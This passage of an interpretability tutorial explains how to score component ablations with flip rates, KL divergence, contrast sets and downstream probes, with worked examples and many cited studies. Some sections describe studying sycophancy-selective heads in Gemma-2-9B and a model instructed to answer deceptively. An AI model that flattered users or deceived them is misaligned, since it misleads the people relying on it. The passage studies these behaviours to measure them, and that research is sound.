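The direction of the flips can be just as informative. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers matched pairs of inputs that call for opposite answers. The two "book" prompts would be such a pair, since one favours "a" and the other a full stop. If an ablation removes the only signal that separates the two inputs, the model gives both the continuation that the remaining components favour, so exactly one of the two predictions flips. Over many pairs the flip rate is 50%, and if the remaining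 components always favour the full stop, every flip goes from "a" to the full stop. Random noise would instead flip close cases in both directions. The proof applies to an idealised model, so real networks may only tend towards this pattern.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating features changed 61 answers from "true" to "false" and 7 the other way. General damage could also bias a model toward one answer, so this test too needs a matched control that ablates the same number of random components and records the direction of their flips.

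Changes with similar flip rates can affect accuracy very differently. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B on grade-school maths problems. Both had nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### When to count flips

Flips are the right measure when the decision itself matters, for example if a model's top choice determines whether a system blocks a message. They also suit the final test of a hypothesis, when we have used other measures to pick out a group of components and want to check whether ablating the whole group changes the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider discrete measures a good fit for this kind of confirmation.

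Flips have an advantage over raw logits because a change common to all logits doesn't affect which is largest, so it cannot cause a false flip. Removing components often shrinks the residual stream, and the rescaling before the unembedding then inflates all the logits together. The predicted token's logit may rise even as its lead over the runner-up (the margin) falls. Oskin found that in some models, the raw logit and the margin gave different directions for the effect up to 45% of the time.

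The inputs must include some whose predictions the intervention could plausibly flip. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists several conditions for interpreting an ablation causally, including that the metric has room to change. Reporting the original margins alongside the flip rate lets readers judge whether the predictions could have flipped, and the average change in margin shows effects too small to flip a prediction.

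Small flip rates should also be compared with those between repeated runs of the intact model. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that, with the weights unchanged, restarting the server, changing the number of inputs processed together or switching to different low-level software flipped between 0% and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. An ablation that flips 1% of predictions may therefore have had almost no effect, unless repeated runs on the same setup give identical answers.

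Finally, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) show in *ProvenAI* that a changed answer from a confident model implies a shift in its output distribution, but that the distribution can also shift without changing the answer. They removed documents from the model's prompt instead of components from the model. Similarly, if ablating the number units flips no labels, the probabilities of all the labels may still have changed, and we have to compare the full distributions to find out.

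## What does KL divergence measure, and what does it miss?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two full distributions and expresses the distance between them as one number. To score an ablation, we run the intact model and the ablated model on the same input and compute

KL(original ‖ altered) = sum over outputs i of p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the probability the intact model gives output i, and q_i is the probability the altered model gives it. The sum runs over all the labels for the object classifier and over the whole vocabulary for a language model. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

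KL divergence is the average drop in log-probability from the intact model to the altered one, over outputs sampled from the intact model. At 0.1 nats, the altered model typically gives these outputs about 10% less probability than the intact model does.

### Two worked cases

Take a model that chooses between three tokens:

| | Original | Altered | KL (nats) | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
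| Close prediction | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.005 | Changes |
| Confident prediction | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.444 | Stays the same |

In the close case, the first token contributes 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.0527 and the second contributes 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.0474. The third token contributes nothing because its probability doesn't change. In the confident case, the contributions are 0.481, −0.037 and 0. The KL divergence is 84 times larger in the confident case, but the most likely token changes only in the close case.

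The order of the two distributions matters. In the confident case, KL(original ‖ altered) is 0.444, but KL(altered ‖ original) is 1.134 because the altered model often picks a token that was very unlikely under the original. Ablation researchers usually use KL(original ‖ altered), which weights each token by its original probability. The score therefore depends mainly on whether the altered model still gives high probability to the tokens the original model was likely to produce.

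### How much KL does a flip need?

Let m be the margin, the top probability minus the second. As Almeida Felicio proved, a flip requires at least m/2 of probability to move between tokens. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that the KL is at least twice the square of the probability that moved. Together these give

KL needed for a flip ≥ 2 × (m/2)² = m²/2

The close prediction has a margin of 0.05, so no change with a KL divergence below 0.00125 nats can flip it. The confident prediction has a margin of 0.97, so flipping it takes a KL divergence of at least 0.470 nats. The measured value was 0.444, so we could have ruled out a flip without looking at the altered probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi prove a version of this bound for confident models, in which the minimum approaches half a nat as the model approaches certainty.

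The bound is tight when the margin is narrow and loosens as it widens. The smallest change that makes the top two tokens equally likely sets both to the average of their probabilities. This change has a KL divergence of 0.0013 nats in the close case and 0.630 nats in the confident one.

A similar bound holds for averages. If every input in a set has a margin of at least m, the share of predictions that flip is at most the mean KL divided by m²/2. With a mean KL of 0.005 and margins of at least 0.5, at most 4% of predictions can flip.

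No KL is large enough to guarantee that the model's top prediction has changed. If an ablation changes the output probabilities from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, the KL is about 2.9 nats, but the top prediction stays the same and only becomes more probable.

### Scoring importance without labels

KL divergence can be computed without correct answers or a chosen pair of words. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) used it instead of accuracy to measure how much a model's predictions changed, whether or not its performance did. The paper studied "rogue" dimensions, a few of the 768 numbers in each token's vector that dominate the usual measures of similarity between tokens. In layers 10 and 11 of the language model XLNet, one such dimension accounted for about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

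Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models relied on these dimensions by setting single dimensions in the last four layers of four models to zero and averaging the KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity hardly changed the predictions, so judging importance by the size of the activations would have picked out the wrong dimensions.

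*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of score to attention heads. Information carried by a pair of heads is redundant if either head alone provides it, and synergistic if only both together provide it. The researchers recorded how strongly each head responded while models answered varied prompts, then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead ranked experts, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. The most synergistic components were in the middle layers.

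They then ablated more and more components, starting with the most synergistic, and averaged the KL across all tokens of the response. In all four models, ablating in this order changed the output more than ablating in random order. They chose KL because many of their prompts had no single correct answer.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran a check on MATH, a set of maths problems with correct answers. Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered accuracy least. This suggests that the components with a high KL score also matter for performance. But the check used noise instead of ablation, so we can't tell from it whether KL and accuracy would agree about the same intervention. The random order is also a weak control, since it draws on all layers while the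 synergistic heads cluster in the middle, so some of the difference may come from depth.

### Importance as what the model cannot do without

So far the components have been parts that the architecture already provides, such as heads. Parameter decomposition instead searches for components, and defines their importance by whether one can remove them without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. For every input, a small auxiliary network gives each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the piece by

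mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can lose any part of its strength. Training keeps the masked model's output close to the original and also pushes every g towards 0. A piece should therefore keep a high score on an input only if the model needs it there.

The 2025 experiments covered only toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an extended version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, using KL to compare the outputs. The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 had some importance at any one token. Two of them work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", a grammatical pattern for which the model has no token. KL helped determine where these pieces matter, but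 the researchers had to examine the text that activates them to learn what they detect.

The definition is strict because removing any combination of unimportant pieces must have little effect on the model's output. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing only one changes the logit, even though removing both does not, so both count as important. If two pieces do the same job, the model needs only one of them, so training could give either one the high score.

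The model satisfies the definition only approximately. With random masks, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that would do the most damage. The KL was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and 25 nats after 160. The importance scores therefore hold for typical removals, but not for every combination.

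### Help and harm look alike

KL is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an ablation made the model better or worse. Suppose the intact model continues "All's fair in love and" with "war" at 0.50 and "love" at 0.45, and an ablation swaps the two probabilities. The KL is 0.005 whichever word comes next in the text. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, rises by 0.105 if that word is "war" and falls by 0.105 if it is "love".

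The sentence comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. This is one of the two heads that make the correct name less likely in sentences about John and Mary. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. Here it suppresses "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

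McDougall and colleagues wanted to know how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. They ablated everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with ablating the head's whole direct contribution to the output:

effect explained = 1 − (mean KL with copy suppression kept / mean KL with the whole contribution ablated)

The result was 76.9% with KL, 82% with the net change in loss, and only 45% with the absolute change in loss. The head harms almost as many completions as it helps. These effects largely cancel in the net change but all count toward the absolute change.

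KL can also miss large changes in the loss. If an ablation raises the probability of the correct word from 0.0001 to 0.001, the loss on that word falls by 2.3 nats. The KL is less than 0.001, because the intact model gave the word such a low probability. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such cases help explain why copy suppression accounts for less of the loss than of the KL. In another experiment, they ablated the head's indirect effects on the output. Including its connection to the other suppressing head in the ablation roughly doubled the increase in loss but barely changed the KL.

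A low KL may therefore be misleading for a hidden function that mainly affects unlikely words. We should report the change in loss alongside the KL where we have real text to compare with.

### Changes unrelated to the function

Suppose the head that marks "book" as a noun or a verb also affects whether the model prefers "big" or "large". Ablating the head changes both, and KL divergence combines the two changes into one score.

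The replacement value can add changes of its own. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three circuits, which are sets of components that earlier researchers had identified as performing a particular task. One circuit predicts the next parameter to describe in the documentation of a Python function. The test kept this circuit intact and replaced everything outside it with activations from a different function definition. In seven of the ten worst cases, the replacement activations came from one particular definition, which had a parameter called "file". The altered model tended to predict "file" even though the word did not occur in the original prompt.

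The KL in these cases also includes the effect of whatever the ablation introduced. Optimal ablation reduces this problem by using the constant replacement that does the least damage.

### Rare effects

A component that changes the output by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, and has no effect on the rest, has the same mean KL (0.002 nats) as a component that changes the output by 0.002 nats on every token. The first might perform an essential function that is rarely needed in the text, while the second might do nothing in particular.

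uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined this problem for the three circuits. For each task they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 sources of replacement activations and computed the KL for all million pairs:

| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
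| Complete a year so that it is later than another | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the first task, the worst inputs often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. If so, those components matter for the task, but an average over ordinary objects would barely show it.

The worst cases for the years are less worrying. After 1694, only a few two-digit endings give a later year in the same century, but the replacement activations came from years ending in 01, after which almost any ending works. So a large KL is expected, and the circuit's top prediction still matched the full model's in all ten worst cases.

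The averages in the table are high partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined every input with every replacement. The original tests used more closely matched pairs, such as ones with the same object and place but different names.

A single component can have equally uneven effects. For the copy-suppressing head, the 5% of completions it affected most accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. We should therefore report high percentiles as well as the mean, and read the inputs that produce them.

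Estimating a high percentile takes a reasonably large sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent inputs, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. There is no such guarantee for the maximum, and a function that is needed once in 100,000 tokens may not come up in the sample at all.

### Text the altered model did not write

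Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had the intact model write each response, then computed both models' next-token probabilities at each position in that text. The share of divergent tokens uses the same set-up.

If the intact model samples its responses from its own probabilities, the expected sum of the per-token KLs equals the KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Even an average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 100 tokens. The altered model then typically assigns the intact model's response about 1/150 of the probability that the intact model assigns it.

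But this KL divergence compares the models' predictions on the intact model's text, and the altered model's own text may be quite different. If an ablated model would start to repeat itself after two sentences, the measurement misses it because the intact model supplies every word. Jung and colleagues saw Gemma's stories degenerate under steering only because the steered model wrote them.

We can include this drift by also having the altered model write responses and comparing the two models' probabilities on them. Even then, KL doesn't distinguish a different but sensible answer from a ruined one, so we still have to read the responses.

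### When the score is smaller than the rounding error

Most components have little effect on any given output, so most ablation scores are tiny. KL is particularly hard to compute accurately when it is this small. Suppose an ablation changes the output probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms in the KL sum are about −0.0001 and +0.0001 and almost cancel, leaving a true KL of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.7, and standard 32-bit numbers of that size are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the rounding error can be larger than the result.

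Yang, Tang and colleagues measured the consequences in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026). In one experiment, they ablated single connections between components of GPT-2 models and scored each connection by KL. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. At the default 32-bit precision, 19% to 59% of the scores were wrong, depending on the task and model, and thousands were negative.

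These errors affected scores below about 10⁻⁶, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were still correct. But at the lower precision of 16-bit numbers, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium were correct.

Users often set negative values to zero, but this hides the error without correcting it and leaves the many wrong scores that are positive unchanged. Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL directly from the logits with a formula that adds only non-negative terms. In the GPT-2 experiments, this removed nearly all the errors.

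Even an accurately computed KL may be too small to interpret. Yang and colleagues ran the same model in two ways that should be equivalent, processing the text all at once and then token by token with stored intermediate results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the true KL between the two runs was about 0.001. An ablation with a KL that small may have changed the model's output no more than a change in how the computer runs the model would. As with small flip rates, we need repeated runs of the intact model for comparison.

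### Comparing inputs that need the function with inputs that don't

Stable arithmetic and percentiles improve the score, but they don't connect it to a function. For that we need a contrast, in which we ablate the same component on two sets of inputs, one that needs the function and a matched one that doesn't:

specificity (difference) = mean KL where needed − mean KL where not needed

specificity (ratio) = mean KL where needed / mean KL where not needed

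Suppose ablating head A gives a KL divergence of 0.30 nats on sentences that depend on the word class of "book" and 0.28 on matched sentences that don't, while ablating head B gives 0.03 and 0.01. Plain KL on the first set makes A look ten times as important as B. The difference between the two sets is 0.02 for both heads, but the ratio is 1.07 for A and 3 for B, so B's effect is much more concentrated on the sentences that need word class. Reporting both the difference and the ratio is best, because the ratio can become huge when the second value is close to zero, where rounding errors are worst.

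As with flip rates, the two sets also have to match in how certain the intact model is. Suppose a component raises the logit of the top token by 1 on every input, and we ablate it. The KL is 0.120 if the top token's probability was 0.50 before ablation, but only 0.014 if it was 0.98. Comparing uncertain with confident predictions could therefore give a ratio of almost 9 for a component that does the same thing on both.

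Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used a contrast to look for heads that handle different kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They wrote system prompts for three characters, one who agrees with users to keep relations warm, one who does so to win approval, and one who does so to avoid conflict. Gemma-2-9B played each character in the same 948 situations. The motive has no output of its own, and the replies were hard to tell apart. A language model asked to identify the character from the reply, choosing among these three and two non-sycophantic characters, was right 57.8% of the time.

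Jain and colleagues set the output of each of 96 heads to zero and measured the KL divergence for the next token under each character. They divided each character's KL by the average for the other two. By this measure, 26 heads were selective for the warm character, and none were selective for either of the others.

The paper uses "specificity ratio" for another quantity, the KL from zero ablation divided by the KL from mean ablation, which compares two replacement values on the same inputs. Jain and colleagues interpret a ratio far above 1 as evidence that the head carries information that its average cannot replace, but the opposite seems more plausible. If zero ablation gives a KL of 0.10 and mean ablation gives 0.01, the average has replaced the head quite well. A high ratio therefore suggests that much of the head's contribution is constant across the inputs used to compute the average.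 It is not evidence that the head matters more for one character.

Another of their scores uses a better control. They removed the directions that distinguish a character from the neutral baseline, and separately removed the same number of random directions:

necessity = (KL for the character's directions − KL for random directions) / (KL for zeroing the whole layer − KL for random directions)

This peaked at 0.063 for the warm character and about 0.01 for the other two. Removing these directions therefore had little more effect than removing random ones, even though probes on the same model distinguished the characters perfectly.

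### What can hand-picked inputs prove?

All three characters faced the same situations, so differences in topic cannot explain the 26 selective heads. But the system prompts differed in length and wording as well as motive, so a head might respond to a phrase in the warm character's description instead of to the motive. The model may also have been less certain of its next word when playing that character, which would inflate the KL for many heads at once and produce selective heads for that character alone, as was observed.

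One way to check this is to compare how spread out the intact model's predictions are under each character. Another is to compute the same selectivity ratio for random directions in the same layers. If the random directions also appear selective for the warm character, the selectivity probably comes from the inputs.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the distinction depends on the system prompts. They wrote situations that called for each kind of agreement without assigning a character, and probes on layer 18 still distinguished the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy. This is evidence that the model represents the distinction, but to support the claim about the heads, we would need to repeat the ablations on those situations and see whether the same 26 heads stand out.

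A contrast only establishes that a component matters more on one set of inputs than on another. The link to a function depends on the researcher's judgement that the function is the relevant difference between the sets. That judgement becomes more credible if several contrasts, each with different side effects, pick out the same component. For word class, we could vary the word before "book" separately from its class:

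| | "Book" is a noun | "Book" is a verb |
|---|---|---|
| "To" comes before | "He took to book collecting" | "She wanted to book a table" |
| Another word comes before | "She wanted the book" | "They book a table" |

Heads that only pass on the word "to" should have similar effects within each row, while a head that carries word class should have different effects across columns. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which heads we suspect would write the sentences, and we would choose the heads using half of the sentences and test them on the other half.

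Like patching, a contrast between two sets of inputs misses a function that both sets need. The model may work out the class of every word it reads, so every sentence would use this function. The best available comparison is then between sentences where the class is hard to infer from the surrounding words and sentences where it is easy. If the head tags words in both, much of its effect will still cancel out.

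## Can a probe reading stand in for the missing output?

A downstream probe can test even a function that every sentence needs, because the probe gives a separate reading for each word. If a head tags "book" as a verb, ablating the head should make it harder to tell from later activations that "book" is a verb.

The experiment has five steps:

1. Collect inputs for which the property is known, such as sentences in which a linguist has marked the nouns and verbs.
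2. Run the intact model on them and record the activations at a late layer, after the component under study.
3. Train a probe to predict the property from most of these activations, and test it on the rest.
4. Ablate the component, run the model on the test inputs again, and apply the probe to the new activations.
5. Repeat step 4 with random components of the same kind from the same layer, as a matched control.

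The effect is the probe's performance on the intact model minus its performance on the ablated one. Performance can be measured by accuracy or by the probe's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its score for the other. The margin is more sensitive, since accuracy has the same threshold problem as the flip rate.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used this design in *MetaOthello* on small transformers that had learned two versions of Othello. A move in the ordinary game flips all the discs it traps, while a move in the NoMidFlip variant flips only the two at the ends of the trapped line. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games, and the model outputs only moves, never the name of the game. Chawla and colleagues therefore trained a probe to identify the game, set the output of one component at a time to zero, and measured how much the probe's margin after layer 5 fell.

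Zeroing the MLP in layer 4 lowered the margin by 3.97, more than zeroing any other component. This figure includes indirect effects, because the attention heads in layer 5 then have less information to pass on. Within layer 5, zeroing one head lowered the margin by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next strongest head.

The result can depend on where we place the probe. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated selected attention heads in a language model with 410 million parameters and measured how much worse a regression on each layer's activations performed in a task about ambiguous words. In the first twelve layers, ablating the selected heads hurt performance more than ablating control heads. In the final layers, this difference disappeared at nearly every stage of training, perhaps because other heads do overlapping work. A probe just after a component mainly shows what that component contributes,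 while a late probe shows how much of the damage from ablation remains near the output.

### Should we keep the old probe or train a new one?

Step 4 uses the probe from the intact model, and this probe can fail even if the information is still there. Suppose it gives verbs an average score of +2 and nouns −2, and classifies every word above 0 as a verb. If an ablation lowers all scores by 3, verbs average −1 and nouns −5. The probe now classifies most verbs as nouns, although the two classes are as far apart as before. Lowering the threshold to −3 would fix this.

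Alternatively, we can train a new probe on the ablated model's activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of what both the old and new probes can miss. An activation stores the same property y twice, as (y, y), and the old probe reads the first number. If the ablation sets that number to zero, the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number without any loss. Whether the model fails depends on which number its later layers use, and neither probe measures that.

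Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models. One task was to report how deeply brackets were nested, and another was to report whether a string contained an odd number of ones. The models output both properties, so Jiang could compare the probes with the models' answers. Removing the direction a probe used reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but very little on the odd-or-even task. After the removal, a new probe was as accurate as the original in every case Jiang checked. In the transformer's first layer, for example, probe accuracy on brackets was 1.000 before and after.

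The new probe can adjust to the altered activations, but the model's later layers cannot, because their weights are fixed. A new probe may therefore succeed by using a copy that the model never reads. The old probe can't switch to another copy, but it may have relied on one the model doesn't use in the first place. We should report both:

- If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the ablation changed how the activations encode the property, or removed one copy of it. The property is still available at that layer.
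- If both fail, the component carried the property to that layer, at least in any form this type of probe can read.
- If neither fails, the property reaches the layer without the component.

The new probe should do at least about as well as the old one, since it could learn the same weights. If it does clearly worse, its training probably went wrong. For a fair comparison, both probes need the same amount of data and the same training procedure, and each matched control needs its own new probe.

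### Did the probe learn the property by itself?

A probe with enough capacity could memorise that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb, and so predict word class from any activation that identifies the word. An ablation might then lower the probe's accuracy by making words harder to identify, without affecting any tagging the model does.

Control tasks measure how well a probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) summarises the method. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "table" might always be A and "eat" always B. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control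 task.

Accuracy can understate the difference between the real task and the control task, which uses random labels. Truong cites a result by Voita and Titov in which a probe at one layer reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control task. Voita and Titov also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which is high if the probe has to be complicated. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random labels took 470.

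We can run both tasks before and after an ablation. If ablating a head lowers accuracy on word class and on the random labels by 10 points each, it has probably removed information about which word is present. If only word-class accuracy falls, the head's role is more specific to word class. Words such as "book", which can be a noun or a verb, provide a further check because knowing the word doesn't determine its class.

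A probe on the raw input shows how well the property can be predicted without any processing by the model. Chawla and colleagues trained one to predict the game from the list of moves alone. Their probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than this baseline, while those on layers 5 to 8 estimated the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy. The early activations might therefore contain nothing about the game beyond what is easy to read from the moves.

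### Faces in networks trained on objects

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested whether five networks trained to classify objects could also detect faces. They retrained only the last layer of each network to distinguish faces from objects, which amounts to training a linear probe. All five networks then classified more than 97% of new images correctly.

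A readout could achieve this without detecting anything specific to faces, for example by recognising that a picture contains none of the usual objects. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the networks on objects that look like faces, such as food arranged with two eyes and a mouth. The networks classified 13% to 20% of these pictures as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning real faces upside down lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, while turning objects upside down did not. So the readout seems to depend partly on how facial features are arranged.

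In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed all pictures with faces from the training data of AlexNet, an older object classifier. They then replaced its last layers with a new classifier for 204 object categories and one face category. The network recognised faces about as well as an ordinary AlexNet. But the first layer of the new classifier has about 177 million weights (43,264 inputs × 4,096 outputs), so it could have learned much of face detection by itself. A control task would show how much.

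Training the same readout on a network with random weights would also help. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found face-selective units in such networks, and these units became less selective after training on pictures without recognisable faces. A readout can therefore succeed even if the network learned nothing about faces from training on objects.

Zhao and Xu and their colleagues identified face-selective units by their responses, which doesn't show that face detection depends on them. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) ablated such units in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Their network was trained without labels to produce similar activations for different views of the same picture. They found face-selective units by comparing responses to faces, bodies, scenes and words. They then froze the network, trained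 a linear readout for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet picture collection, and set the face-selective units in all layers to zero.

In the ten most affected categories, the share of pictures with the correct label among the readout's top five fell by 53.2 percentage points. Ablating the scene-selective units, by contrast, raised that share by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories using one set of pictures and measured the drop on another, so selecting the worst cases does not explain the large drop. Ablating random sets of units of the same size produced no meaningful differences between categories.

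ImageNet has no category for faces, and the damaged categories included several dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". The experiment therefore shows that the face-selective units help the readout recognise dogs and objects that often appear with people, but it does not measure face detection. The readout also stayed the same, so a new one might have recovered some of these categories.

Another test by Prince and colleagues came closer to measuring face detection. They ablated the face-selective units in the first five layers and recorded the activations in the sixth. The response to faces there fell sharply compared with the response to other pictures, so the early units do feed later ones. To find out whether the network can still detect faces, we could train a face-versus-object readout on the intact network, as Zhao and colleagues did, then ablate the early face-selective units and test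 both that readout and a new one trained after the ablation. Ablating the scene-selective units instead would serve as a control.

The experiment is simpler in a model that can name what is in a picture. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that takes in pictures and sound and responds in words. Suppressing its face-selective units made it worse at identifying faces, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had little effect. This is evidence that face-selective units play a causal role in that model, but we can't assume the same of an object classifier that never had to name a face.

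### Does a change in the reading predict a change in behaviour?

To see how well a probe reading can replace an output, we can study a property that has both. The experiment on true and false statements in *Decodability is Not Causality* did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively and took its activations at layer 20, just before it output "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features, gave them 16,384 features to choose from. If feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i, and the probe has weights w, then

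probe reading ≈ sum over i of f_i × (w · d_i)

The researchers ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe (w · d_i), and separately by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then ablated features that ranked high on both lists ("shared") and an equal number that ranked high only on the probe list ("probe-only").

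Ablating 54 shared features produced the 27% of flips mentioned earlier, and ablating 16 produced 13%, compared with 6% for probe-only features. But the probe's reading had a larger relative shift for the probe-only features (0.24) than for the shared ones (0.05), so we would have chosen the wrong features if we had relied on the reading alone.

The shift in the reading is partly built into the experiment, because the researchers ablated the features at the same layer as the probe, and removing features that point along the probe's direction is bound to change its reading. The flips are the informative result. The amount removed does not explain them, since the 16 features best aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the activation's size and the shared ones for only 5.7%.

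Five ways of choosing 16 features gave these averages over five runs:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Greatest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The first row shows that a probe can help find features that affect the model's answers. Alignment ignores f_i, so a well-aligned feature may rarely be active. When the researchers also accounted for each feature's strength, the features they chose changed both the probe reading and the answers more than any other set did. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than removing these 16 features did.

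When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. This gap was in the same direction as in the main comparison, but smaller. The results also come mainly from one layer of one model. Still, they show that how much a set of features changes a probe's reading can be a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour.

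### Why a nearly perfect probe can point in a useless direction

A probe can predict a property almost perfectly from directions that have no effect on the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one cause of this to the way researchers fit probes for numerical properties. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

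weight = (covariance with the property) / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

In a sample of n examples, even a direction unrelated to the property has some covariance with it by chance. If s is the activations' standard deviation along that direction and the property has a standard deviation of 1, the chance covariance is typically about s/√n. Dividing by the variance, s², gives a weight of about 1/(s√n), which grows without limit as s approaches zero. The probe therefore puts large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

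With 8,000 examples and no penalty, an unrelated direction with s = 1 gets a typical weight of 0.011, while one with s = 0.001 gets a weight of 11. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the weights become 0.005 and 0.000009. The penalty has little effect on directions whose variance is large compared with λ/n, but it suppresses the near-constant ones.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two models. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process in which an unseen state changes at random and determines how likely each symbol is. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on how probable each of three hidden states is, given the symbols so far. The transformer never outputs these state probabilities, but they determine what its output should be. The researchers could therefore change the state probabilities along the probe's directions and compare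 the new output with the correct one.

The second model was Llama-2-7B, which completed prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probe predicted the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. To test the probe's direction, the researchers took the value of one person's activation along it and inserted that value into another person's activation. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the first person's birth decade.

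For comparison, they also trained a direction to have the right effect on the output, ignoring how well it predicted the property:

| Model | Method | Error in predicting the property | Error in the output after intervention | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Hidden Markov | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
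| Hidden Markov | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The least-squares probes predicted best but had almost no effect on the output. For Llama, the error without any intervention was 13.7. The ridge probes predicted less well, but their directions were 26 to 29 degrees from the directions trained on interventions, while the least-squares directions were almost at right angles to the trained directions.

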